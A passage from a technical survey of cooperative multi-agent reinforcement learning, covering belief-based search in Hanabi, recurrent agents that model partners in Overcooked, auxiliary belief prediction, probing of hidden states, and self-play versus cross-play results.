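| 2,000 | 77.2% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 180 million | 24.48 |

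Going from the first row to the last takes 1,200 times as many rollouts and adds 0.27 points.

A player can reproduce a teammate's search because both start from the same public record. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) covers teams without such a record. Its agents plan a joint sequence of actions, but limited communication means their beliefs are based on different data, so the same planner can give two agents different plans.

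### What the guarantee covers

Lerer and colleagues prove that search can't make the blueprint much worse:

$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{blueprint}} \;\geq\; -\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$V$ is the expected score, $T$ the maximum length of the game, $\Delta$ the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, $|A|$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of rollouts per move. The proof switches the team from the blueprint to search one move at a time. At each move, the chosen action can be worse than the blueprint's by at most twice the largest error in the estimates. More rollouts make the errors smaller, and the losses add up over at most $T$ moves.

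The result requires an exact belief, so teammates must follow the policy that the searching agent attributes to them. It also requires a simulator that matches the real game and a deterministic blueprint that everyone knows. The result holds for both versions of SPARTA, but not when two players search independently.

The bound is very loose. For a game of 60 moves with 20 actions, a range of 25 points and 10,000 rollouts per move, it allows a loss of 600 points. Reducing that to one point would take 3.6 billion rollouts per move. The theorem shows that search is safe as the number of rollouts goes to infinity, but the evidence that it is safe with a realistic number comes from the scores.

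| Blueprint, two players | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| Q-learning network | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

The percentages are the share of games that were perfect. Search improved every blueprint, and when both players searched, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 1.09 points to 0.15. Single-agent search also helped larger teams, raising the Simplified Action Decoder's score from 23.01 to 23.91 with five players.

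Training a network to imitate search can preserve some of this gain without searching during play. Lerer and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 1.3 million games to imitate SmartBot with single-agent search. Without search, the network scored 23.32, about a quarter of the way from SmartBot's own score to its score with search. Adding search to the network raised its score to 24.37.

### Replacing the exact belief with a network

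Exact beliefs take a lot of computation and memory when the blueprint is a recurrent network. After each action by a teammate, the searching agent has to run the blueprint for every possible hand and store a separate hidden state for each one. *Learned Belief Search* makes three changes to single-agent SPARTA.

A recurrent belief network predicts the player's hand from its history, one card at a time, as in the previous section. The researchers train it on games between blueprint players, where the true hands are available as labels. During play, the agent samples hands from the network and throws out any that contradict the visible cards.

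**Shorter rollouts.** Each simulation stops after a set number of moves and uses the blueprint's value estimate for the rest of the game.

The recurrent part of the blueprint receives only public information, and a separate feed-forward part processes the cards the player sees. The program can therefore use the same hidden state for every sampled hand instead of replaying the game from the start for each one.

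The researchers compared this method with exact search at different hand sizes, using rollouts of 16 moves. They made the seven-card game harder by cutting the hint tokens from eight to four.

| Cards per hand | Blueprint | Exact belief | Learned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 s per game) | 24.48 (47 s) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 s) | 24.76 (42 s) |
| 7 | 23.67 | Ran out of memory (64 GB) | 24.26 (58 s) |

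In the standard game, search with the learned belief scores 0.04 points lower than exact search and runs 4.6 times as fast. Cutting the rollouts to a single move makes it almost 36 times as fast as exact search, but it keeps only 55% of exact search's improvement on average. Each extra card in a hand can multiply the number of possible hands by up to 25. With six cards, exact search is about eight times slower, while search with the learned belief barely slows down.

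In the standard game, the learned belief accounts for slightly more of the time saved than the shorter rollouts do. With the learned belief and full-length rollouts, a game takes 121 seconds and the score is 24.42, so the belief network alone lowers the score by about 0.10 points. Stopping after 16 moves more than halves the remaining time and recovers 0.06 points, even though a full simulation should be more accurate than an estimate. According to the paper, players who search with full rollouts more often reach situations the blueprint rarely saw in training, where the belief network is unreliable. The belief failed completely in 0.1% of those games, compared with 0.0083% with the shorter rollouts. This is a weakness because search is most useful when it finds moves the blueprint has neglected.

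The guarantee no longer applies because the belief is approximate, but the ban on independent search still holds. When both players used the method, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34.

### Changing several moves at once

SPARTA evaluates one move at a time and assumes that the players follow the blueprint afterwards. It therefore can't find a pair of moves that helps only if both players change, which is the same problem as with the 9-point plan in game E. Checking every joint plan for two successive moves in Hanabi would require comparing about $20^{20}$ plans, because the second player must choose one of about 20 replies to each of the first player's 20 or so actions.

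*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) avoids listing plans by continuing to train the blueprint network during the game. The agent samples situations from the belief, simulates the next few moves, and adjusts the network's weights for 5,000 to 10,000 training steps. It then compares the tuned network with the blueprint on 10,000 sampled games. If the tuned network outscores the blueprint by more than a threshold, the agent uses it for those few moves before searching again.

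For joint search, the program samples from the public belief and tunes a policy for both players. Each player could in principle repeat the calculation, since it uses only public information. In the experiments, Fickinger and colleagues ran each search once and gave the result to both players, so they did not test whether two machines would end up with the same network.

They also tested a harder version of Hanabi with only two hint tokens, because scores in the normal game leave little room for improvement.

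| Method | Normal game | Two hint tokens | Perfect games, two hint tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 24.23 | 22.99 | 17.5% |
| SPARTA, one player | 24.57 | 23.60 | 25.9% |
| Fine-tuning, one player, three moves ahead | 24.59 | 23.61 | 27.9% |
| SPARTA, both players | 24.61 | 23.67 | 26.9% |
| Fine-tuning, both players, one move each | 24.62 | 23.76 | 31.0% |

Looking further ahead for one player was almost no better than SPARTA in either game. Changing both players' moves together helped when hints were scarce. The difference of 0.09 points between the last two rows is less than two standard errors, but the difference in perfect games is nearly three standard errors, so the benefit is probably real. Search takes a lot of computation at any depth. Single-agent fine-tuning took 69 seconds per move to look one move ahead and 88 seconds to look three ahead, on 20 CPU cores and two GPUs.

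### Staying close to the blueprint

Another way to let everyone search is to limit how far each player departs from the blueprint. If the departures are small, beliefs based on the blueprint stay nearly correct, and nobody has to reproduce anyone else's search. Sokota and colleagues built this into their update-equivalence framework as mirror descent search. The agent estimates the value $q(a)$ of each action by rollouts, then reweights the blueprint's probabilities:

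$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{blueprint}}(a)\, e^{\eta\, q(a)}$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how much weight the estimates get. Suppose the blueprint discards with probability 0.9 and plays the card with probability 0.1, and playing is worth 0.375 points more. The probability of playing rises to only 0.14 with $\eta = 1$, but to 0.83 with $\eta = 10$. In Hanabi the agent takes the action with the highest new probability, so it switches to playing only if the gain exceeds $\ln(0.9/0.1)/\eta$, which is 0.22 points when $\eta = 10$. SPARTA's fixed threshold does not depend on how strongly the blueprint prefers its own move.

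Sokota and colleagues prove that the update can't lower a cooperative team's expected score if the step is small enough, the action values are exact and the blueprint gives every action some probability. These conditions don't strictly hold in Hanabi, where the belief is learned and the step is chosen by experiment. Steps that were too large reduced the gain and could lower the team's score below the blueprint's.

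A search that stays close to the blueprint also preserves its style of play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied such a search to a Hanabi blueprint trained on human games. The search greatly improved the blueprint's scores in games with copies of itself, and it predicted human moves at least as well as the blueprint alone.

Ataraxos, a 2025 system by Sokota and colleagues, scales up the same combination of a belief network, rollouts and one restrained update. In Hanabi, its scores rose with each additional player who searched. With five players, search by the whole team raised the average score from 23.485 to 24.410 and the share of perfect games from 27% to 58%.

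In Stratego, a competitive board game with hidden pieces, search raised Ataraxos's skill rating from 2095 to 2218. Removing the penalty for moving away from the trained policy cut the rating to 1733, far below the 2095 it had without search.

### Choosing between an exact, a learned and no belief

Sokota and colleagues compared several of these methods in two-player Hanabi, using blueprints of nearly equal strength. The seven-card game again has four hint tokens.

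| Method | Belief | Players searching | Time per move | Five cards | Seven cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | None | None | – | 24.23–24.24 | 23.66–23.67 |
| SPARTA | Exact | One | 3 s | 24.57 | Not feasible |
| SPARTA | Exact | Both | 450 s | 24.61 | Not feasible |
| Fine-tuning | Exact with five cards, learned and retrained with seven | Both | 180 s with five cards, 310 s with seven | 24.62 | 24.18 |
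| SPARTA | Learned | One | 1 s | 24.52 | 24.17 |
| Mirror descent search | Learned | Both | 2 s | 24.62 | 24.28 |

**Number of possible histories.** An exact belief is practical up to roughly the 10 million possible hands of standard Hanabi. If only one agent searches, it is the better choice at that size because it has no training error and the guarantee applies. A seven-card hand has up to 6 billion combinations, which is too many for an exact belief. An agent can reproduce a teammate's search only if the list of possible hands is much shorter, at a few thousand.

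With a few seconds per move, a learned belief lets every player search, provided each one stays close to the blueprint. With minutes per move, players can also make joint changes by fine-tuning, which is worth considering mainly if the blueprint coordinates poorly. *Learned Belief Search* got its best results by using about 18 of 24 training hours for the blueprint and the other six for the belief network.

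**Value of what actions reveal.** A grounded belief takes less compute but loses part of the gain from search. In Stratego, Ataraxos kept less than half of that gain, with a rating of 2148, when its belief treated the opponent's moves as random.

**Strength of the blueprint.** Search adds less as the blueprint improves. In *Learned Belief Search*, exact search added 4.15 points to a blueprint that scored 15.38, but only 0.24 to one that scored 24.42. An agent with no simulator, or with only milliseconds to act, has to rely on the blueprint alone. A better-trained blueprint can also outperform search on a weaker one, as Fan and Farina showed in November 2026 with their transformer, which uses its history directly and keeps no explicit belief over hidden cards.

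| Players | Ataraxos, no search | Ataraxos, all players search | Fan and Farina's transformer, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 24.654 | 24.777 |
| 3 | 24.612 | 24.863 | 24.962 |
| 4 | 24.466 | 24.852 | 24.949 |
| 5 | 23.485 | 24.410 | 24.864 |

The transformer scores higher than the searching team at every team size. Almost all of its computation happens during training, whereas a searching team has to search again on every move. Search might improve the transformer, but with two players it could add at most 0.22 points.

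## Leaving the tracking to a recurrent network

Fan and Farina's transformer learned whatever it stores about its teammates' hints by training to score points. A designer can train a recurrent network the same way, by feeding it the agent's observations and rewarding the team's score. The designer doesn't have to write an update rule for the task, but training determines what the hidden state holds, and finding out afterwards takes some work.

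### What reward teaches a network to remember

If two histories leave a network in the same hidden state, the agent acts the same way after both. Training leads the network to give them different hidden states only if acting differently earns more reward.

In the coloured-card example, agent 1 hints only if agent 2's card is red, which happens half the time, and several turns pass before agent 2 acts. Playing a red card leads to an average score of 24, playing any other card to 21, and discarding to 22.5. If agent 2 forgets whether it got a hint, it averages 22.5 whichever move it picks. If it remembers, it can play after a hint and discard otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 22.5 = 23.25.

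The only training signal is those 0.75 points, and no label marks the card as red. When a game goes better than the network predicted, the training algorithm works backwards through the earlier steps and strengthens the weights that carried the hint forward. The hidden state after a hint comes to differ from the hidden state after silence, in whatever way leads to the right choice later.

The same arithmetic shows when reward gives an agent little or no reason to remember. If discarding were worth 24.5, agent 2 would discard regardless of the hint and would gain nothing by storing it. There is also little to remember about a teammate whose habits never vary, because training can build those habits into the weights. If agent 1 explores, choosing at random between a hint and silence with probability $\epsilon$, the gain from remembering shrinks to $0.75 \times (1 - \epsilon)$.

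### Keeping exploration out of the signal

Hu and Foerster designed the Simplified Action Decoder to deal with exploration. Their agents estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action, except that with probability $\epsilon$ they pick at random. A teammate who knows this policy should expect action $u$ after history $\tau$ with probability

$$P(u \mid \tau) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[u^*(\tau) = u] + \frac{\epsilon}{|U|}$$

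where $u^*(\tau)$ is the greedy action and $|U|$ is the number of actions. The second term is noise, and it does the most damage to rare signals. Suppose Hanabi players reserve one of 20 actions for a hand that has a 2% chance. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the highest rate in these experiments, seeing that action should raise the hand's probability to only 0.79. Without exploration it would rise to 1. A recurrent network can't do better than this, because Bayes' rule already extracts everything the action reveals.

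The Bayesian Action Decoder avoids the noise by drawing whole prescriptions from a shared seed. The Simplified Action Decoder has each agent pick two actions at every training step. The game executes only the first, which may be random. The second is the greedy action, which teammates receive as an extra input on the next step. If agent 1's greedy action is to hint but the random draw makes it stay silent, agent 2 sees the silence and also learns that agent 1 would have hinted. An update based on the greedy action has no noise term, so it is the same deletion and rescaling as in the explicit method, but the recurrent network has to learn to approximate it.

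After training, the agents stop exploring. The action everyone sees is then the greedy one, so it can serve as the extra input and the agents need no side channel. The method assumes that teammates can observe one another's actions. If teammates see only an action's effects, Hu and Foerster suggest training a model to infer the action from them.

They first tried it on the matrix game where an earlier version of the Bayesian Action Decoder reached only about 9.5 points out of 10. Plain Q-learning also averaged about 9.5, and adding the greedy action raised the average to 9.97 over 100 runs. In Hanabi, its advantage is less clear. Each entry below is the best of 13 training runs, except the explicit method's, and the share of perfect games is in brackets.

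| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 (58.6%) | – | – | – |
| Plain recurrent agent | 23.97 (50.5%) | 23.69 (40.3%) | 22.76 (19.4%) | 21.29 (4.9%) |
| Recurrent agent with a joint value estimate | 23.96 (50.3%) | 23.99 (50.4%) | 23.79 (38.9%) | 21.80 (5.0%) |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.01 (52.4%) | 23.93 (48.1%) | 23.81 (41.5%) | 23.01 (13.9%) |
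| The same, also trained to predict hidden cards | 24.08 (56.1%) | 23.81 (49.7%) | 23.47 (33.9%) | 22.25 (7.3%) |

With two players, the new method beat the explicit one by 0.09 to 0.16 points on average but played fewer perfect games. Hu and Foerster suspect that the difference arose because the explicit method's agents trained under a more lenient scoring rule.

The second row weakened the case for explicit beliefs more. A recurrent agent with no special treatment of exploration already matched the explicit method's average, so the explicit method's earlier win over recurrent agents was probably due in part to how those agents were trained. The greedy action added little with two players. It helped most with five, raising the best score from 21.80 to 23.01 and the average over all 13 runs from 21.18 to 22.06. One likely reason is that a player in a five-player game watches four teammates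 between its own turns. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, at least one of those four moves is random 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a single teammate. But that explanation would also predict a gain with three players, and there was none.

The method also takes far fewer resources to build. It needs no sampled hands or public belief, and it ran on one machine with 40 CPU cores and two GPUs. But these networks were hybrids too, because their input included a grounded belief about the cards. Explicit beliefs were also useful after training, since search with an exact belief still improved the same agents.

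Hu and Foerster also point to hand-written "hat-coding" programs, in which one hint carries a coded message to every other player at once. These programs come close to perfect scores with three to five players. The Simplified Action Decoder makes actions easier to interpret but doesn't explore different conventions, which may be why its agents never found a comparable one.

### What Overcooked agents learn about their partners

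An agent's scores don't show what its network has stored. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) examines the hidden states of agents that learned from reward alone. The agents played Overcooked in five kitchens of at most 5 × 5 tiles.

The partner in this experiment consists of two fixed networks, one that puts ingredients in the pot and one that serves the soup. Each job has a cooldown that sets how many steps the partner must wait between actions, so a partner might be quick at cooking and slow at serving. Each cooldown came from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} in training and {0, 2, 3, 8, 10} in testing. The learner can't see the cooldowns, but it has an extra action that sets which job the partner works on. Its best choice depends on the cooldowns, which it must work out from the partner's behaviour.

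The learner's own cooldown was 2 throughout. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the learner faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn a good policy.

They compared this learner with three others: a memoryless network, a recurrent network trained with a single constant partner, and a recurrent network that met the full range of partners but couldn't choose which job they did. The first learner earned more than the memoryless network and the one trained with a single partner. It also gave partners more time on the job they were faster at.

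The researchers used linear probes to find out what the hidden states contained. A linear probe is a single-layer classifier trained on a network's stored hidden states after the network has finished learning. The probes were trained to predict the partner's speed at one of the two jobs, using data from 46 partners, with 20 episodes for each partner in each kitchen. A control probe received random numbers instead of the hidden states.

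At the start of an episode the probes did no better than the control. Their accuracy rose as the learner watched its partner work, and ended highest for the learner that had varied partners and could assign their jobs. It was lowest for the learner that couldn't assign jobs, lower even than for the one trained with a single partner. This fits the calculation for the coloured cards, since knowing that a partner is slow at serving is of little use to an agent that can't reassign it.

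This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers split the data by episode, training the probe on 16 of each partner's 20 episodes and testing it on the other four. Every partner therefore appears in both sets, so the probes were never tested on a new combination of speeds. The learner without control also saw different evidence, because its partner changed jobs on a fixed schedule. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from what was useful for the learner to store.

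A second experiment tested whether the learner could revise its estimate. The researchers trained a new learner in 600-step episodes. In half of these, a different partner took over at a random point between 30% and 70% through. In testing, the learner always started with a partner that was fast at cooking and slow at serving, then switched at step 300 to one that was slow at cooking and fast at serving. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested. The learner moved its partner from mostly cooking to mostly serving, and its hidden states shifted towards those from episodes played entirely with the second kind of partner.

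In a third experiment, the learner could see only its own position, its orientation and whatever it was holding, while its partners prepared ingredients with varying amounts of random behaviour. The learner averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for a memoryless agent. The researchers describe this as partner modelling too, but their only evidence is the score. The comparison with the memoryless agent is weak evidence of partner modelling, because an agent that can't see the pot needs memory just to keep track of it. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more persuasive because both agents had memory.

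In the main experiment the probes recovered the partner's abilities, but nothing in the study required the learner to track the partner's knowledge. The result is also consistent with the benchmark audit, in which memory failed to help in Overcooked, because the agents in that audit always played with their training partners. The study supports the narrower claim that reward can make a recurrent network infer a teammate's hidden trait if the trait varies and the network can act on it. Whether the same holds for what a teammate has seen remains to be tested. Mon-Williams and colleagues also leave open whether such networks could learn how their partners perceive them.

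### Training a network to predict what is hidden

Reward gives weak guidance about facts that are only occasionally useful. A designer can therefore add an output that predicts something hidden and correct it against the true value during training, when the program can see the whole game. The output can be discarded after training, since its purpose is to shape the network's memory. The teammate predictions in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* work this way.

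Extra predictions don't always help. In the Hanabi table above, predicting cards raised the score with two players but lowered it with three, four and five. Even with extra predictions, an agent may not store much hidden information. *SkyNet* (2026) applied linear probes to agents for a card game with face-down cards, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games. It scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Probes on the baseline agent never scored above 0 for the total of either player's hidden cards. Probes on an agent with extra belief outputs, conditioned on the player's own point of view, reached 0.168 for the opponent's hidden cards and 0.076 for its own. This was the only version to score above 0 on both, but a linear probe still couldn't recover most of the hidden information.

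A more direct approach feeds the prediction to the policy. One network reads the history $h$ and outputs a distribution over something hidden, $s$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\phi(s \mid h)\big]$$

and the minimum is reached when the predicted probabilities match how often each $s$ goes with each $h$ in the training games. The network therefore learns the teammates' conventions without anyone writing them down, provided that the training games contain them. A second network, the policy, takes the prediction as input. This counts as explicit tracking in the sense used here, although the update rule itself sits in trained weights.

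*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds a belief model to a foraging task in which two agents collect food on a 7 × 7 grid, each seeing only two squares in any direction. The model is a recurrent network, trained on games between self-play teams, that predicts the full state from an agent's partial observations. It located hidden food correctly about 42% of the time and the teammate about 36%, compared with 9% for random guessing.

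| Method | Return (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| ROTATE with a belief model | 0.89 (0.87–0.90) |
| ROTATE with recurrent policies | 0.75 (0.72–0.77) |
| CoMeDi, an earlier method, with recurrent policies | 0.70 (0.68–0.72) |

Better tracking may account for only part of the 0.14 gain, which came from a belief model that is wrong more often than not. ROTATE trains an agent to work with unfamiliar partners, and during training it often swaps one policy for another mid-episode. A recurrent policy that is swapped in receives a hidden state it can't use. With the belief model, the policies need no memory of their own, and they all take the same kind of state estimate as input. The experiment can't separate this benefit from the benefit of knowing where the food is.

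In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Paul Pritz and Kin Leung also predict the state of the environment. Their belief model learns from random play before the agents start learning to act. Across three random seeds per task, the method ended ahead of two recurrent baselines in three grid worlds, where agents query an oracle to locate a treasure, gather scattered rewards, or search for keys and an exit.

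The fourth grid world, HoneyComb, is the only one that depends on what teammates know. Ten agents start in the middle of a hexagonal field with a reward in each of its six corners. Two of the rewards are larger, and only two agents know which. The other eight could find out by watching where those two go. Agents that reach the same corner earn a bonus. Pritz and Leung report comparatively poor results there, both for their method and for the baselines. They attribute this to the training data, in which the informed agents move at random and so reveal nothing about the larger rewards.

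A predictor trained on agent 1's random hints keeps the probability of red at 0.5 after a hint, even once agent 1 starts hinting only for red cards. More training on the same data wouldn't fix this. As with the learned beliefs in Hanabi, the model has to be retrained on games between the current policies.

The form of the output also matters. In the treasure task, the belief model outputs a mean and a variance for the treasure's location. Before anyone asks the oracle, the mean is roughly at the midpoint of the three possible corners, a point that never contains treasure. The large variance signals uncertainty, but a single mean can't represent that the treasure is in one of three corners.

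### Predicting what a teammate knows

A designer who wants a network to track a teammate's knowledge has to train it to predict that knowledge, but many recent systems predict something else. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to predict a partner's intentions in Overcooked, such as picking up an onion. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) keeps a separate part of its internal model for teammates and trains it to predict what they will do. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) estimates the states of teammates that an agent can't currently see, for teams that can't communicate and whose members can watch only one teammate at a time. These predictions may be useful, but none predicts what the teammate has observed.

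*Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) does predict private information. In its version of bridge, two partners bid in turn while the opponents always pass, and a belief network estimates the partner's 13 cards from the bids so far. Training alternates between updating the belief network on games played with the current policy and improving the policy with the new beliefs. HoneyComb lacked this retraining.

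The method also rewards agents for being easy to read. If $x$ is an agent's true private information and $b_{t+1}(x)$ is the probability its partner gives to $x$ after seeing the agent's action, the extra reward is

$$r_c = \ln b_{t+1}(x) - \ln b^*(x)$$

where $b^*(x)$ is the highest probability the partner has given to the truth so far. If a hint raises the partner's probability for the true colour from 0.5 to 0.625, it earns 0.22, and if it raises it to 1, it earns 0.69. An action that only restores a belief the partner held earlier earns nothing.

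In bridge, agents without the extra reward learned faster at first but ended up with lower scores, and so did agents that trained the belief network only once. In a second task, a silent guide could see which of three landmarks was the goal and a listener couldn't. With the reward, the guide learned to approach the goal and the listener followed. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and moved to a point between all three landmarks. In this version, each agent had its own belief model, so the guide had to judge its actions by what it would have inferred from them itself.

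The reward seems to matter at least as much as the belief. In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a nested belief, computed from card counts and hints, that estimates what a teammate believes about the teammate's own hand. A player can't calculate this exactly, because the teammate sees the player's cards and the player doesn't, so the program fills in the player's most likely hand. The nested belief alone brought no improvement over the baseline, so an agent can receive accurate information about a teammate and still not use it. Agents that also earned a reward for hints that corrected a teammate's belief improved by about two points in five-player games.

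A network can also learn nested beliefs. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant of the tiger problem to show where the obvious method goes wrong. Player 1 listens at the doors, and half the time the tiger growls and reveals its door. Player 2 stands further away and can hear whether the tiger growled, but not from which door. Player 2 should conclude that player 1 is certain of the tiger's location after a growl and uncertain after silence.

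Suppose training shows player 2's network one sample at a time from player 1's belief, either "left" or "right". After a growl, player 1 is certain, and the sample is "left" half the time because the tiger is there half the time. After silence, player 1 gives each door a probability of 0.5, so the sample is also "left" half the time, and the two cases can't be distinguished. If the network has to predict ten samples together, the cases differ, because all ten always agree after a growl but agree after silence only with probability $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.002. In the experiments, agents solved the game when they learned from ten samples but failed when they learned from one.

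Moreno and colleagues' larger test was a competitive game, so it is only indirect evidence about teams. Two players gather rocks, papers or scissors, and each does best by working out what the other has collected. Agents that predicted this beat agents of the same size without a belief model, and agents that also predicted the opponent's beliefs did better still. Predicting the opponent's actions and observations didn't help. The belief models were trained to predict a short hand-written summary of the game, which was probably much easier than predicting everything the opponent saw.

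### Checking what a network tracks

A probe is the simplest way to check whether an agent tracks a teammate's knowledge. Its labels should record what the teammate has observed, such as whether the teammate has passed the recipe indicator in the redesigned Overcooked. The test data should include partners that the probe never trained on. A second probe trained only on the agent's current observation is a useful baseline, since any fact it recovers needs no memory. If the probe fails, the network may still store the fact in a form that a linear probe can't read.

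A probe's success doesn't prove that the agent uses the information the probe recovers. A hidden state carries traces of many past inputs, and the probe may itself be combining them into an answer. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' data, probes recovered partner speeds better than chance even from the agent that had trained with one constant partner, although nothing in its training rewarded it for telling partners apart.

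One behavioural test is to swap the partner mid-episode, leave the agent's hidden state alone, and record whether and how quickly the agent changes its behaviour. A memoryless agent should take the same test, because some changes are just reactions to what is visible at that moment. An agent that never encountered a swap in training may fail even though it models its partner well in ordinary episodes, which is why Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a separate agent for their swap test.

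Training a second agent without memory shows whether memory helps with the task, while clearing a trained agent's hidden state partway through an episode shows whether that agent depends on memory. Clearing the hidden state is a crude test, since it erases everything the agent remembered, not just what its teammates know, and may put the network in a state it has never been in.

A more precise test would copy a hidden state from one episode into another. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose starting one agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner, and comparing it with an agent that starts fresh. If the stored information guides its choices, the first agent should assign the right job sooner. They left this test for future work.

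The same idea can be used to test whether an agent acts on its memory of what its partner knows. A designer could run a kitchen twice, once with the partner walking past the recipe indicator and once without, and then bring both runs to the same visible state. Any difference in what the agent does next must come from its memory of what the partner saw or of something else that differed between the runs. Copying the hidden state from one run into the other should then transfer the behaviour too. If it doesn't, the agent isn't acting on that memory, even if a probe can decode it from the hidden state.

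## Working with a teammate who follows different conventions

Most of the methods described so far infer what a teammate knows from what it does, which works only if the agent knows the policy behind the behaviour. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, write the belief update in a form that makes this plain. When agent $i$ sees teammate $j$ take action $a$ and then receives observation $o$, its belief in each possible history $\tau$ becomes

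$$b'(\tau, a, o) \;\propto\; b(\tau)\;\pi^j(a \mid \tau)\;p(o \mid \tau, a)$$

The first factor comes from the old belief and the last from the rules of the task. The middle factor is the teammate's policy, which an agent has to guess if it has never met this teammate.

In the three-colour example, agent 2 assumes that agent 1 hints if the card is red or blue. If agent 1 actually hints whatever the card is, the chance of green after a hint is still 0.2, but agent 2 sets it to 0. With the scores used earlier (24 for playing a red card, 21 for any other, 22.5 for discarding), agent 2 plays the card and expects 22.875 points. It gets 22.5 on average, the same as for discarding, so the mistake doesn't lower the average score here. If agent 1 instead hints only when the card is green, agent 2 still plays after a hint, and the team gets 21 points.

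### How a search agent's belief can run out of hands

A search agent with an exact belief is especially vulnerable to a partner who follows different conventions. After each move by a teammate, a SPARTA agent rules out every hand for which the blueprint would have acted differently. If the partner departs from the blueprint even once, the agent rules out the true hand, because the blueprint would have chosen a different action for it.

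If the blueprint would not have made that move for any hand on the list, the list is empty at once. More often, some wrong hands survive, and the agent keeps searching as if one of them were correct. In the example, agent 2 is left with red and blue. If agent 1 later gives an ordinary colour hint and the card turns out to be green, agent 2 deletes those two as well and has nothing left to sample. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that SPARTA's belief "may have null support when partners deviate even slightly" from the blueprint.

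Even a partner that follows the blueprint on 99% of its moves will depart from it at least once in 26% of games, if it makes 30 moves per game and its departures are independent. Human moves are much harder to predict. Hu, Wu and colleagues trained a network on about 235,000 human games of Hanabi, and its top prediction matched 64% of human moves in games it was not trained on. An agent that updated its beliefs as if people always made the predicted move would rule out the true hand within three human moves about three quarters of the time.

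A learned belief degrades more gradually, because a network trained on games with some exploration rarely gives a hand a probability of exactly zero. Hu, Wu and colleagues say this gradual degradation matters more than speed when the partner is a person, although speed was the original reason for learning the belief.

### The drop from self-play to cross-play

Researchers measure the problem by training the same algorithm several times from different random seeds and pairing the results. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard definitions. For $S$ trained policies, with $J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ the average score when policy $i$ takes the first seat and policy $j$ the second,

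$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(\pi_i, \pi_i), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$$

The cross-play gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score. For the Simplified Action Decoder in two-player Hanabi, the gap is most of the self-play score. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that twelve separately trained agents averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. Muglich and colleagues reported a cross-play score of 6.26, using thirteen agents from the same public release. Neither paper explains the difference between the two cross-play scores.

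The agents fail because training leaves them free to choose among equally good conventions. The Bayesian Action Decoder's agents used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Another run could settle on "green" and "blue" and score just as well, but a player from the first run would misread a player from the second. Other-Play, a method from 2020, trains each agent with partners for whom the colours are shuffled, so no colour can acquire a private meaning. Its agents scored 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play in tests by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, and 23.1 in self-play and 16.88 in cross-play in tests by Muglich and colleagues. The designer has to specify which things are interchangeable, and shuffling colours can't prevent arbitrary conventions that don't depend on colour.

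Changing the network's input can also close much of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) presents R3D2, an agent that reads the state of the game as text and scores each legal move from the move's text description. R3D2 has a recurrent memory, keeps no explicit belief, and learns by ordinary self-play, but in two-player games its cross-play score was on par with its self-play score. Sudhakar and colleagues think the text helps because two situations that differ only by a swap of colours look nearly the same to the network. The input format was not the whole explanation, since a version that read text but chose from a fixed list of moves did worse in cross-play. R3D2 also did better than the baselines when paired with agents from other algorithms, though all of these partners were programs, and each method had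 three training runs.

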